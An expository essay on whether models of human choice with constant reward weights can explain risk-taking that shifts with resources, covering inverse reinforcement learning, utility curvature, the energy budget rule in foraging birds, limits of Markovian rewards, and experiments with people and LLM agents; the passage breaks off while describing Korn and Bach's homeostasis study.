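# Constant reward weights and state-dependent risk attitudes in models of human choice

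## What does a model with constant reward weights assume?

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often use a reward function to describe what a person wants. This is a rule that assigns a number to every action in every situation. Usually, the rule scores an outcome on a few features, such as money gained or danger faced, multiplies each score by a number called the feature's reward weight, and adds up the products. Researchers fit the weights to choices the person has made, then use them to predict new choices or to train a robot or software agent to act as the person would want.

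Most models of human choice give each person one set of reward weights and apply it in every situation, whether or not the person is in debt or hungry. But a gambler who has lost all day or a forager short of food at dusk may treat a bet quite differently from someone with savings and a full stomach. Their weights may have changed, their preferences may be the same while their circumstances differ, or the measurements may just be noisy. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know what a constant-weight model assumes.

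### The linear reward

Let s be the state, meaning the facts about the person and the situation on which a choice may depend (resources held, time left, hunger), and let a be the action. With gain as the first feature and danger as the second, the model is

r(s,a) = w1·f1(s,a) + w2·f2(s,a)

where w1 is positive and w2 negative for anyone who likes gain and dislikes danger. Suppose one action brings Δf1 more gain than another and Δf2 more danger. The person is indifferent between them when w1·Δf1 + w2·Δf2 = 0, that is, when Δf2/Δf1 = −w1/w2. Sign aside, w1/w2 is the extra danger the person accepts for one more unit of gain. This is the trade-off rate, and the state does not appear in it. A street may be more dangerous at midnight than at noon, so the features change and the choice may change with them, but the exchange rate between gain and danger stays where it was.

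Robot-learning papers still write preferences this way. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot tries to recover one vector of "true preference weights" and adds up the weighted features along a whole path. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, point out that multiplying all the weights by ten changes no ranking, so only the direction of the vector matters. They also repeat an old defence of linearity, which they credit to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell: a modeller can put whatever is nonlinear into the features. For example, "danger while hungry" could be a feature with its own weight. So saying that someone's weights are constant means little until the modeller specifies the features.

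### Getting the weights from choices

People do not choose the same thing every time, so the fit needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the standard one by supposing that the person also responds to things the observer cannot see. If these unseen influences follow a Gumbel distribution, the probability of an action is the softmax of the action values:

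P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

Here Q is the value of the action, σ is the size of the noise, and the sum runs over all available actions. When a choice has no later consequences, Q is simply r. With two options, and with σ absorbed into the weights, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model for pairwise comparisons, in which the log odds of choosing A over B equal the reward of A minus that of B. The analyst then looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses this method for noisy preferences and produces a single linear model.

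Suppose a person faces two kinds of choice, a hundred times each. In the first, the bold option offers 10 more points than the safe option and 10 percentage points more danger, and the person takes it 73 times. In the second, the bold option offers the same 10 extra points but 20 percentage points more danger, and the person takes it 27 times. The log-odds of taking the bold option are ln(73/27), or very nearly 1, in the first case and very nearly −1 in the second. The weights on points (w1) and danger (w2) therefore have to satisfy 10·w1 + 10·w2 = 1 and 10·w1 + 20·w2 = −1. This gives w1 = 0.3 and w2 = −0.2, a trade-off rate of 1.5 percentage points of danger per point gained. The person should then take the bold option half the time when it offers 20 more points and 30 percentage points more danger.

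Doubling both weights would leave the trade-off rate unchanged but raise the 73 per cent to 88. So once the model includes noise, the overall size of the weights becomes meaningful, as a measure of how consistently the person chooses. Fitting the model does not test whether the weights are constant, though. If the person had made 48 of the 73 bold choices on 50 days with money in hand and the other 25 on 50 days without, the fit would give the same two weights, which would not describe the person on either kind of day.

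Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, typically from sequences of actions whose effects arrive later. Q then includes the value function, the expected total of future reward from the state the action leads to. In the linear version, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, the analyst looks for weights under which optimal behaviour would produce the same average feature totals as the person's behaviour did. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, including one that is zero everywhere. Rawat and Rust describe a less trivial case, in which a modeller adds a bonus for entering a state, subtracts it on leaving, and predicts exactly the same behaviour. The two reward functions predict different behaviour only when the consequences of actions change, which is when a prediction would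 be most useful.

Liu, Wu and Liu (2019), in *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to 23 students in Beijing who pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned 10 points, and a burst lost everything earned on that balloon. The bursting point was equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 128 pumps, so a player maximising average points would stop at 64. The students averaged 29. Several of the eleven features in the fitted reward described the recent past, such as whether the previous balloon had burst at this size, so the policy responds to a recent burst even though the weights are constant. Thirty balloons per student were too few for individual fits, so Liu and colleagues split the students at the median number of pumps and fitted separate weights for each half. The model therefore assumes that the weights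 are the same for everyone within each half, as well as across situations.

### Utility and wealth

Economists usually model risk with expected utility instead. They assign each outcome a value through a utility function u and assume that people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average of u. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. For a risk-averse person, it is lower than the gamble's average payoff.

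Two quantities measure how strongly u curves at wealth x. Absolute risk aversion, A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra unit of money falls as wealth rises. It describes a person's attitude to gambles for fixed sums. Relative risk aversion, x·A(x), describes their attitude to gambles for a given fraction of wealth.

An even chance of winning 60 or losing 40 is worth 10 on average. The table shows this gamble's certainty equivalent, as a gain or loss, for a person who owns 100 and for the same person owning 1,000.

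| Utility of total wealth x | Absolute risk aversion | Relative risk aversion | Certainty equivalent at 100 | Certainty equivalent at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Exponential: −exp(−x/100) | 0.01 | x/100 | −2.01 | −2.01 |
| Logarithmic: ln x | 1/x | 1 | −2.02 | +8.76 |

With logarithmic utility and wealth of 100, the average of ln 160 and ln 60 is ln 97.98, so the gamble is equivalent to a sure loss of 2.02 and the person refuses it. At wealth of 1,000, the average is ln 1,008.76 and the person accepts. Linear utility accepts at both levels, and this exponential function refuses at both. Only the logarithmic function predicts a choice that changes with wealth, and it does so without changing itself, so a switch from refusing to accepting is not by itself evidence that the person's preferences have changed. If the stakes also grow tenfold, the person with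 logarithmic utility refuses again, with a certainty equivalent of −20.2, the same fraction of wealth as before.

### Danger as an objective, danger as variance

The danger weight describes how someone trades money against safety. This is separate from their attitude to variable amounts of money, which depends on the curvature of the utility function. Someone may put an enormous weight on injury and still be indifferent between a sure £10 and a coin toss for £20 or nothing, if neither option risks injury. The linear reward predicts this indifference because the average of w1·f1 depends only on the average gain.

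When a person has exponential utility and gains are normally distributed, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is exactly the mean minus A/2 times the variance. A linear model that uses variance as its danger feature, with a weight of 1 on the mean and −A/2 on the variance, therefore ranks these gambles as the person does. For other gambles the formula is an approximation. The bet in the table has a mean of 10 and a variance of 2,500, so the formula gives 10 − 0.005 × 2,500 = −2.5, while the true certainty equivalent is −2.01.

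The person with logarithmic utility can be described in the same terms. At wealth 1,000, their absolute risk aversion is 0.001 and the formula gives 8.75, very close to the true 8.76, but the weight on variance must fall from 0.005 to 0.0005. So the same person, without changing, has a fixed utility function in the first description and state-dependent reward weights in the second. Some disputes about whether weights change are probably about which description is in use. Others are not, since a person might also come to want different things when hungry, and no single function of wealth would capture that.

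"Constant" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that a person gives the same answer when asked the same question in the same circumstances a month later. It can also mean that the weights hold across states, from poor to rich or fed to hungry, or that weights fitted to one kind of gamble predict choices in another, so that a student's choices in the balloon game would predict how they buy insurance. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, a person's danger weight could halve whenever they are hungry and still appear stable over time to a researcher who always tests them after lunch.

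### One risk number per person

A recent experiment shows how much can depend on a single parameter. Wenning Deng, Ketika Garg and Dean Mobbs of Caltech published it in PNAS in June 2026 as *Linking Compromise and Responsibility Attribution to Risky Decision-Making in Dyadic Foraging*. According to Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, players foraged among nine locations while a cartoon predator threatened to capture them. They played 120 rounds alone against two predators with different attack rates, then 60 rounds with a stranger, and earned money in proportion to their points. The preprint, *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, reports an exploratory sample of 250 people and a confirmatory sample of 514, or 764 in total.

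Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave the same task to language-model agents and compared them with the 764 people. Location x pays x² points, from 1 to 81, and a capture costs 10. Players know the payoffs but have to learn the chance of attack. The model values each location, for a player on their own, as

Q(x) = V(x)·(x²)^θ − (1 − V(x))·10^θ

where V(x) is the player's current estimate of the chance of staying safe there. One parameter sets how fast V changes with experience, and another sets how far each lesson spreads to neighbouring locations. The exponent θ is the risk parameter: 1 is risk-neutral, lower values are averse and higher ones risk-seeking.

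Suppose a player estimates the chance of safety at 80 per cent for location 5 and 50 per cent for location 7. With θ = 1, the values are 18 for location 5 and 19.5 for location 7, so location 7 has the higher value. With θ = 0.74, the average that Okada and colleagues report for people, the values are about 7.6 and 6.2, so location 5 has the higher value.

The table gives the results from solo play. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model from Meta. The θ values for the three persona prompts come from a separate validation run with 50 agents per prompt.

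| Group | Mean θ (standard deviation) | Mean location | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (764) | 0.74 (0.33) | 4.94 | 11.40 |
| Llama, no persona (100) | 0.65 (0.19) | 4.26 | 11.62 |
| Llama, "averse" prompt (200) | 0.33 | 3.11 | 7.70 |
| Llama, "neutral" prompt (200) | 0.70 | 4.45 | 12.09 |
| Llama, "risky" prompt (400) | 1.40 | 7.18 | 14.68 |

Without a persona, the agents are close to the human average but have little more than half the human spread. Okada and colleagues added the persona prompts to widen the agents' spread. Oddly, the "averse" prompt describes θ = 1, since it tells the agent that the best choice has the highest average payoff and that it should weigh gain and loss evenly. Agents with this prompt had a θ of 0.33 and earned the fewest points of any group in the table.

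Perhaps these agents overestimated the danger further forward. An agent with pessimistic beliefs and an agent with a strong distaste for risk can make the same choices, and the fit distinguishes them only by assuming a particular learning rule. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that behaviour alone does not determine both beliefs and rewards. So θ summarises behaviour under the assumed theory of learning, and I would be wary of reading it as the agent's (or the person's) attitude to risk alone.

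A single θ can account for some changes in behaviour. People went to location 5.66 on average under the milder predator and 4.23 under the fiercer one, and the model can produce this difference without a change in attitude because V differs between the two. But Q doesn't include the points a player has already banked or the number of rounds remaining. The exponent applies separately to each round's payoff, so a player with 1,000 points and a player with none face the same problem. The same exponent also transforms both gains and losses, so the model can't represent a special dislike of losses. And because Okada and colleagues fix the softmax noise at the same level for everyone, the model can fit an erratic player only by adjusting θ or the learning parameters, so some of the spread in θ may reflect inconsistency rather than risk attitude.

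In one of the models for the paired rounds, the risk parameter θ shifts by a fixed amount once a partner arrives. This model gave the best fit for 21 per cent of people. For 68 per cent, a model with an unchanged θ and a separate weight on the partner's expected choice fitted better.

People's behavior after a capture is harder to explain. In the paired rounds, when a player and their partner were at the same location and the partner had not just moved, the player stepped forward by about 0.17 of a location after a successful harvest and back by about 0.19 after a capture. In the model, only learning can produce this retreat, and learning has slowed considerably by that stage. At the average human learning rate, one capture then lowers the estimated safety of a location by at most 0.07. A temporary change in risk attitude after a loss would also produce a step back. So would regression to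 the mean, since captures are more common on rounds when a player has gone further forward than usual. Fitting a model whose θ stays fixed from round to round cannot show which of these explanations is right.

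## Can fixed weights still produce risk-taking that changes with resources?

A person can keep the same goal and still switch between caution and risk-taking as their resources change. This happens most sharply around a need threshold, a level of resources below which the situation becomes much worse. Examples include the money needed to pay Friday's rent and the fat a small bird needs to survive a winter night.

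### A game with a ten-point target

Suppose a person playing a game wins a prize if they finish with at least 10 points and nothing otherwise. Points beyond 10 are worthless. On each turn, they choose between a sure 3 points and an even chance of 6 or 0.

With one turn left and 8 points, the person should take the sure option, because it brings them to 11 and guarantees a win, while the gamble wins only half the time. With 5 points, they should gamble, because the sure option brings them only to 8, which is too few to win, while the gamble reaches 11 half the time.

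If the person has 5 points and two turns, they should play safe again, because two sure options take them to 11. If they gamble first, they reach 11 half the time. Otherwise they still have 5 points with one turn left, and their best option is to gamble again. Gambling first therefore gives them a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 chance of winning.

The table gives the chance of winning after each choice, if the person plays as well as possible afterwards.

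| Points in hand | One turn left: sure 3 | One turn left: gamble | Two turns left: sure 3 | Two turns left: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

An analyst unaware of the target might fit a linear model with separate weights on the mean and variance. Both options have a mean of 3, and their variances are 0 and 9, so the model predicts the gamble if the variance weight is positive and the sure option if it is negative. The last-turn choice at 5 points requires a positive weight, but the last-turn choice at 8 points and the choice at 5 points with two turns left both require a negative one. No constant weight on variance fits all three choices, even though the person had the same goal throughout.

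If the person picks the better option 88 per cent of the time on the last turn, the fitted variance weight is −0.22 at 8 points and +0.22 at 5 points. An analyst who pooled equal numbers of choices from the two point totals would miss this difference, fitting a weight of zero and predicting that the person picks each option half the time in both states.

A model with a single feature, "finished with at least 10 points", and a constant weight of 1 gets every choice right. When the person chooses on the last turn, a resulting total is worth 0 below 10 points and 1 from 10 upwards. On the second-to-last turn, a resulting total is worth the chance it gives of finishing with at least 10 points, which is 0 below 4 points, 0.5 from 4 to 6, and 1 from 7 upwards. From 5 points, the sure option leads to a total worth 1, while the gamble leads to one worth either 1 or 0.5, so the model favours the sure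 option. From 0 points, the sure option leads to a total worth 0, while the gamble can lead to one worth 0.5, so the model favours the gamble.

The value function plays the same role as the utility function in a one-off choice. Its shape depends on the time left, so the person's attitude to variation in points does too. But the model can only capture this effect if its state includes both the points in hand and the number of turns remaining.

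### The energy budget rule

Biologists met the same problem in small birds, which cannot feed at night and starve if they reach dusk with too little fat. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, go back over the standard model, which David Stephens published in 1981. Let R be the reserve the bird needs at dusk, and let each feeding option lead to a normally distributed reserve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of a shortfall is

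Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bird does best by making z = (R − μ)/σ as low as it can.

When options have the same mean, the effect of σ depends on whether μ is above or below R. If μ is above R, the numerator is negative, and a small σ makes z more negative. If μ is below R, the numerator is positive, and a large σ brings z down towards zero. The derivative of z with respect to σ is (μ − R)/σ², which changes sign at μ = R. This gives the energy budget rule, under which a bird that expects to have enough should choose the steadier food, and a bird that expects to fall short should choose the more variable one.

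With R at 100, a bird with an expected reserve of 110 has a 2.3 per cent chance of a shortfall when σ is 5 and a 31 per cent chance when σ is 20. For a bird with an expected reserve of 90, the chances are 97.7 and 69 per cent. The second bird should even accept less food on average in exchange for more variability, since an option with a mean of 85 and a σ of 20 leaves it short 77 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent for a mean of 90 and a σ of 5.

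In the model, a linear description of the bird that gives the mean a weight of 1 must give variance a weight of (R − μ)/(2σ²), a formula Lim and colleagues take from earlier work by Caraco and Lima. With σ at 20, this weight is −0.0125 for the bird expecting 110 and +0.0125 for the bird expecting 90, although both birds are trying to survive the night.

Early support for the rule came from feeding experiments with juncos, which the next section describes, but later results were less favorable. Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets, and by Lim and colleagues' count only 10 support the rule. Kacelnik and El Mouden prefer a perceptual explanation, in which an animal remembers large amounts of food less precisely than small ones and compares the most typical remembered amounts, so it underestimates variable food. This predicts risk aversion at every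 budget, but only 8 of the 35 studies found it consistently. The explanation also implies that an animal would take a steady 5 items over an even chance of 4 or 8, and so get less food on average.

Lim and colleagues defend the budget rule by considering how much a wrong choice reduces survival. In their example, with R at 1 and σ at 0.33, a bird with an expected reserve of 1.1 reduces its chance of survival by 38 percentage points if it picks the variable food over a constant one. The reduction is 6.5 points at a reserve of 1.5 and less than a hundredth of a point at 2.3. The effect of a wrong choice is also small far below the threshold, where the bird will almost certainly die whatever it eats. Selection against mistakes would be very weak at either extreme, so Lim and colleagues expect weak preferences or indifference there.

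This is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to refute. If the rule allows animals far from the threshold to make any choice, only experiments near the threshold can provide evidence against it, and the experimenter has to know where the threshold is.

When reserves are far from the first threshold, a second threshold can determine the choice. Suppose the bird needs 1 unit to survive and 3 to breed, and survival and breeding count equally. If its expected reserve is 2.9 with either food, the constant food guarantees survival but rules out breeding, for a combined score of 0.5. The variable food, with a σ of 1, raises the score to about 0.72. A well-fed bird should therefore choose the variable food, even though the one-threshold rule favors the constant food.

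The energy budget rule can also fail when reserves are low, because a bird can starve before dusk. Consider a bird with reserves of 2 that needs 7 at dusk, four hours away, and dies at once if its reserves reach zero. After subtracting the energy used in foraging, a steady patch adds 1 unit an hour. A variable patch adds 4 or removes 2 with equal probability, so it also adds 1 on average. Both patches lead to an expected 6 at dusk, which is less than the bird needs, so under the rule it should choose the variable patch.

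If the bird tries the variable patch straight away, it has a 50% chance of surviving and otherwise starves immediately. If it spends one hour on the steady patch first, it has 3 units. A bad hour on the variable patch then leaves it alive with 1 unit, and two good hours in a row would still save it. Its overall chance of survival is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so it should start on the steady patch even though it expects to fall short. With reserves of 5 and an hour to go, it should choose the variable patch, because the steady patch would leave it at 6, which is too few to survive.

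Lim and colleagues describe an older model with this property, in which the daytime danger dominates early in the day and fades as dusk approaches. A researcher who measured the birds' reserves but not the time of day would see hungry birds sometimes avoid and sometimes seek variable food.

### Food against danger

Foraging also exposes animals to predators, so they must trade off food against safety. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, put both in the same units. They define an animal's reproductive value V(x,t) as the number of surviving offspring it can expect to produce from time t onwards if it is in state x. This is a value function, with offspring as the reward.

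Their example is a vole with energy reserves x. If it stays under cover, it uses up 1 unit of energy. If it comes out, a predator kills it with probability z, and otherwise it finds food worth e units. The vole should come out when

V(x + e − 1) − V(x − 1) > z·V(x + e − 1)

where V is its reproductive value at the next time step. The left side is the number of offspring the meal is worth. The right side is the chance of death times the offspring the vole would lose by dying.

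If V rises with reserves but flattens out, there is a critical reserve level below which the vole should emerge. For example, suppose that V, as a share of its maximum, is V(x) = 1 − exp(−x/10), and that the food item is worth 3 units. The vole should then come out if its reserves are below 13.0 when the chance of death is 10 per cent, but only below 8.1 when it is 20 per cent.

The rule becomes simpler if time runs continuously. Over a short interval dt, an action with net intake g and death rate m leaves the animal alive with probability 1 − m·dt and changes its reserves by g·dt. Its expected reproductive value is then (1 − m·dt)·V(x + g·dt), or approximately

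V(x) + [g·V′(x) − m·V(x)]·dt

apart from changes in V with time, which are the same for every action. The animal should therefore choose the action with the highest g·V′(x) − m·V(x). A more dangerous action is worth taking if the extra death rate per unit of extra intake is less than V′(x)/V(x). This ratio is the animal's trade-off rate between food and danger, the quantity that a linear model with constant weights fixes at −w1/w2.

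The table uses the same V and compares an animal with 2 units of reserves to one with 20. Moving into the open gives each animal 1 more unit of food per hour and raises its death rate by 0.05 per hour.

| | Reserves of 2 | Reserves of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 0.181 | 0.865 |
| V′(x) | 0.0819 | 0.0135 |
| Trade-off rate, V′(x)/V(x) | 0.452 | 0.0157 |
| Net benefit of coming out | +0.073 | −0.030 |
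| Better action | Come out | Stay under cover |

The hungry animal accepts 29 times as much danger for a unit of food as the well-fed animal does. This is because food is worth six times as much to the hungry animal, and the well-fed animal would lose almost five times as many future offspring if it died.

These two animals have the same attitude to variable amounts of food. V is exponential, so its absolute risk aversion is 0.1 at every level of reserves. Both animals would give up the same small amount of average intake to avoid the same small variation, as long as the variation could not starve them. They differ only in how they trade food against the risk of being eaten. A researcher who varied only the food would miss this difference, while one who tested them with a predator might conclude that their whole attitude to risk had changed.

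Some ecologists use a foraging rule that ignores an animal's energy reserves. As *The Many Faces of Fear* recounts, Gilliam and Fraser proposed that prey should feed wherever the ratio of mortality to foraging rate is lowest. Suppose that cover offers 1 unit of food at a death rate of 0.01 and the open offers 2 units at 0.06. The ratios are 0.01 and 0.03, so by this rule both animals in the table should stay under cover, even though the hungry one is at greater risk of starving. The fish model in *Dining in danger* uses a version of this rule but drops predation from the calculation when the fish is losing energy, treating starvation as the immediate concern. In effect, the fish has two trade-off rates and switches between them, whereas V′/V would change gradually.

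Other losses can also be expressed in reproductive value. Houston and McNamara, in *Foraging currencies, metabolism and behavioural routines*, do this for the damage that hard work does to an animal's condition.

V can be less smooth than it is in these examples. To model a single day, McNamara and colleagues suggest giving the animal a fixed value at dusk if it has enough fat for the night and zero if it doesn't, then working backwards hour by hour. The ten-point game has the same structure, with points in place of fat and turns in place of hours. V is steep just below the threshold, so an animal there should accept a lot of danger for a little food. Well above the threshold, more food adds almost nothing to V.

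### Rewards that arrive step by step

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise the total of a stream of rewards. The reward at each step is usually a single number that depends only on the current state and action. Researchers call such a reward scalar and Markovian. The total, or return, is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

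A designer can make an agent risk-averse in a one-off choice by changing the reward, for example by replacing money with its square root. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that this method cannot make an agent cautious about its total return. If γ is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No reward function can therefore produce a return equal to the logarithm of the original one, or to its exponential, power or quadratic transformation. Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant do not change the agent's attitude to risk.

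A small case shows why. Let γ be 0.5 and let three actions, A, B and C, be available at every step, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. Taking A once and B forever after gives a return of 1. So does taking C forever, because 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 1. Any new reward function R′ that preserves the ranking has to preserve this tie, which means that

R′(A) + R′(B) = 2·R′(C)

The new reward for C is therefore exactly halfway between the other two, so it cannot come from a risk-averse utility function. Taking A forever returns 2, B returns 0 and C returns 1. A risk-averse utility function would put C more than halfway, because risk aversion means valuing a sure 1 above an even chance of 2 or 0.

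The full proof extends this to any number of actions and states. Each sequence has a discounted count for every state–action pair, and its return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by that pair's reward. When γ is at least 0.5, suitably ordered sequences can mix any two pairs in any proportion. This creates enough ties to make every reward in the new function consistent with the old ones.

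Skalse and Abate study ways of combining several rewards into a ranking of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They show that if a scalar Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking, then a fixed weighted sum of the rewards can too. No scalar Markovian reward can reproduce the ranking given by "keep expected safety above a certain level, then maximise gain", except in trivial cases where the limit never matters or the two objectives agree. A researcher who insists on one memoryless reward per step is therefore committed to constant weights on those objectives.

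The theorem on returns has limits too. It covers every conceivable sequence, including ones the environment never allows, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether it holds for γ below 0.5 (practitioners typically use 0.9 or more). Both results concern whole rankings. If the designer only needs one policy to rank first, some Markovian reward will achieve that, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. But a learning agent often learns a policy that falls short of the best, so the ranking of the other policies matters.

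### Adding the running total to the state

Fixed weights may still produce risk-taking that changes with resources if the state includes the reward accumulated so far. A person who knows their running total can then treat the next gamble differently at 5 points than at 8, while the reward still depends only on the current state.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent needs to know its running total. The agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is its average total minus three times the variance of that total. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. The second policy is better, but an agent that doesn't remember the first reward can't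 follow it.

Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences a Markovian reward can represent. One requirement is that a past experience doesn't affect how someone ranks the possible futures that follow it. The person in the ten-point game violates this requirement if the model records only the latest turn, because the points already earned change how they rank the sure option and the gamble. Including the points and turns in the state removes the violation.

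For a utility function of total wealth, the repair is simple. At each step, the model pays the utility of wealth after the step minus the utility of wealth before it. The payments add up to the utility of final wealth minus the utility of initial wealth, and everything in between cancels. (This is exact when γ is 1. With discounting, each payment needs a correction for its date, so the date has to go into the state as well.)

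With logarithmic utility, the earlier bet of winning 60 or losing 40 gives rewards of 0.470 and −0.511 at a wealth of 100, an average of −0.020. At a wealth of 1,000, the rewards are 0.058 and −0.041, an average of +0.009. The model therefore reproduces the switch from refusing to accepting while the reward weight on "change in log wealth" stays at 1.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem. Once the state includes the running total, most conceivable sequences become impossible, since nobody can go from 5 points to 50 on a payment of 3, and the theorem depends on those sequences being possible. Skalse and Abate discuss a similar exception for environments that branch like a tree, with only one route to each end state. There, the designer can set the reward at each end state to any transformation of the return. They object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment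 and that the reward wouldn't carry over to a different one.

The objection seems weaker against a running total. An agent can keep a total by addition, without a map of the environment, and the logarithm of wealth means the same thing in a casino as on a farm. A threshold transfers less well between environments, because the amount of fat a bird needs depends on how cold the night is.

Adding the running total of wealth to the state accommodates every utility function of final wealth, but not every rule that people have called risk aversion. A penalty on variance is one exception. In Bowling and colleagues' case, a reward for finishing on exactly 1 would lead to the right policy but would not reproduce all the agent's rankings. A sure total of 0 and a sure total of 2 both have zero variance, while a coin toss between them has a variance of 1. A penalty on variance therefore values the toss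 below the average of its two outcomes, whereas the expected value of any function of the total is exactly the average of that function's values at 0 and 2.

For someone fitting a model to human choices, the harder problem is deciding which total to add. It might be lifetime wealth, today's winnings, or whatever is left after this month's bills. The person may keep one account and the analyst another. Each addition also spreads the data over more states. If a player in the foraging task that Okada and colleagues modelled had privately set themselves a target for the day, no single value of the risk parameter θ could follow them as they approached it. (An artificial agent with a limited supply of fuel or money needs its balance in the state for the same reason.)

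### Risk preference and risk response

Some writers would say that all these decision-makers have changing risk attitudes. Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello (2022), in *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning*, call a risk attitude "dynamic" if it changes with wealth or past decisions, and "static" otherwise. One of their examples is a quiz-show contestant who can leave with $500,000 or guess at the last question, with an even chance of ending up with $1,000,000 or $32,000. Guessing yields $516,000 on average, but most people would presumably take the $500,000.

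But a contestant with logarithmic utility of total wealth should take the money if they own less than about $6.8 million, and guess if they own more. Alnazer and colleagues' label "dynamic" would apply both to this contestant, whose utility function is fixed, and to one whose preferences had changed.

The agricultural economist Travis Lybbert makes a more useful distinction, between a risk preference and what he calls a "risk response". A risk preference is part of how a person values outcomes. A risk response is a change in behaviour that occurs because the person is near a threshold, where a small gain or loss now has large consequences later.

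A hypothetical family of herders has logarithmic utility over the size its herd will eventually reach. Herds of 15 or more grow to 30 animals, and smaller herds dwindle to 5. Someone offers the family an even chance of gaining or losing 5 animals. If winning would leave the herd at 15 or more and losing would leave it below 15, the gamble gives an even chance of ending up with 30 or 5, which the family values about as much as a sure 12. With 12 animals now, the family would end up with 5 if it refused, so it should gamble. With 18, it would end up with 30 if it refused, so it should refuse. With 25, it would end up with 30 whatever happened, so it is indifferent. An economist who assumed that the family cared about its current herd size would find it risk-seeking at 12 animals, risk-averse at 18 and risk-neutral at 25. Researchers have looked for this kind of reversal in a survey of household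 finances, which a later section covers.

One way to tell whether someone is taking risks to reach a target or has come to like risk more is to change the target while keeping their resources fixed. The player with 5 points and one turn left should take the sure 3 if the target is 8 and gamble if it is 10. If it is 12, neither option can reach it. A player who had become fonder of risk because they were behind would gamble at all three targets. Another way is to offer a gamble whose winnings can't count towards the target. The player should then keep gambling only if their preference has changed.

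Both tests require the researcher to know the threshold. In a laboratory game the researcher sets it, but a real household may face several at once, some known only to its members. And if the rules never change, choices alone may not show which of two models is right. The bonus that Rawat and Rust describe, added on entering a state and subtracted on leaving it, could make a safe herd look like something the family enjoys for its own sake. A model with that bonus would predict the same choices as a model in which the family values only what the herd will become. Their predictions would differ if, for instance, someone insured the herd against falling below 15. A family that cared about the future would then lose its reason to gamble at 12 animals, but the model with the bonus would still predict gambling.

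## Do people take more risk when they are short of what they need?

Experiments on this began with birds. Thomas Caraco and colleagues let yellow-eyed juncos, a small sparrow, choose between a feeder that always held the same number of seeds and one where the number varied around the same average. Birds with energy to spare preferred the steady feeder, and birds running short preferred the variable one (recounted in De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021, *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*). Stephens built the energy budget rule on this result. Researchers have since put people in similar positions, usually by giving them points to collect and a target to reach.

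### Eight choices and a target

Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, had 18 people make choices in blocks of eight while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Each choice was between a likely small number of points and a less likely large one. People who reached the block's target kept their points, and people who missed it lost them all. Kolling and colleagues measured need as "risk pressure":

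risk pressure = (target − points so far) / choices left

Someone who is 120 points short of a target with four choices left needs an average of 30 points per choice. If the next choice earns nothing, they need an average of 40 from the remaining three, although the target hasn't changed.

The safer option had the higher average payoff about three times in four, and people preferred it by default. As the pressure rose, they moved towards the riskier option, even after allowing for the options' difference in value (t(17) = 6.88). Dividing that figure by the square root of 18 gives a standardised effect of about 1.6, so nearly everyone probably moved in the same direction. This effect size doesn't measure how many more risks they took.

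Risk pressure is only a rough guide to the best choice. With one choice left and a gap of 50 points, an option worth 40 points can't close the gap, however likely it is to succeed. Kolling and colleagues therefore built a nearly optimal model that accounts for the options on offer and the choices still to come. People usually took the riskier option when it was better according to the model, but they took the safer option more reliably when that was better. This remaining caution could come from a steady dislike of risk on top of the wish to reach the target, or from not looking far enough ahead.

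Kolling and colleagues describe the shift as a change in people's attitude to probability, but a person whose only goal is to keep the points would shift too, as in the ten-point game. In brain scans, as risk pressure increased, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain's midline, rose when people chose the safer option and fell when they chose the riskier one. This finding is compatible with both accounts, because a person with a fixed goal would also have to keep track of the pressure.

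### Starving on a screen

In *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, Korn and Bach (2015) asked people to stay above zero energy points rather than reach a target. Their 22 participants started each trial with 1 or 2 points and chose one of two places to forage for up to three days. They lost a point every day and gained points on days when foraging succeeded. Anyone who reached zero starved and won nothing from that trial. Participants didn't see the results of their choices, and Korn and Bach paid them for two trials drawn at random.

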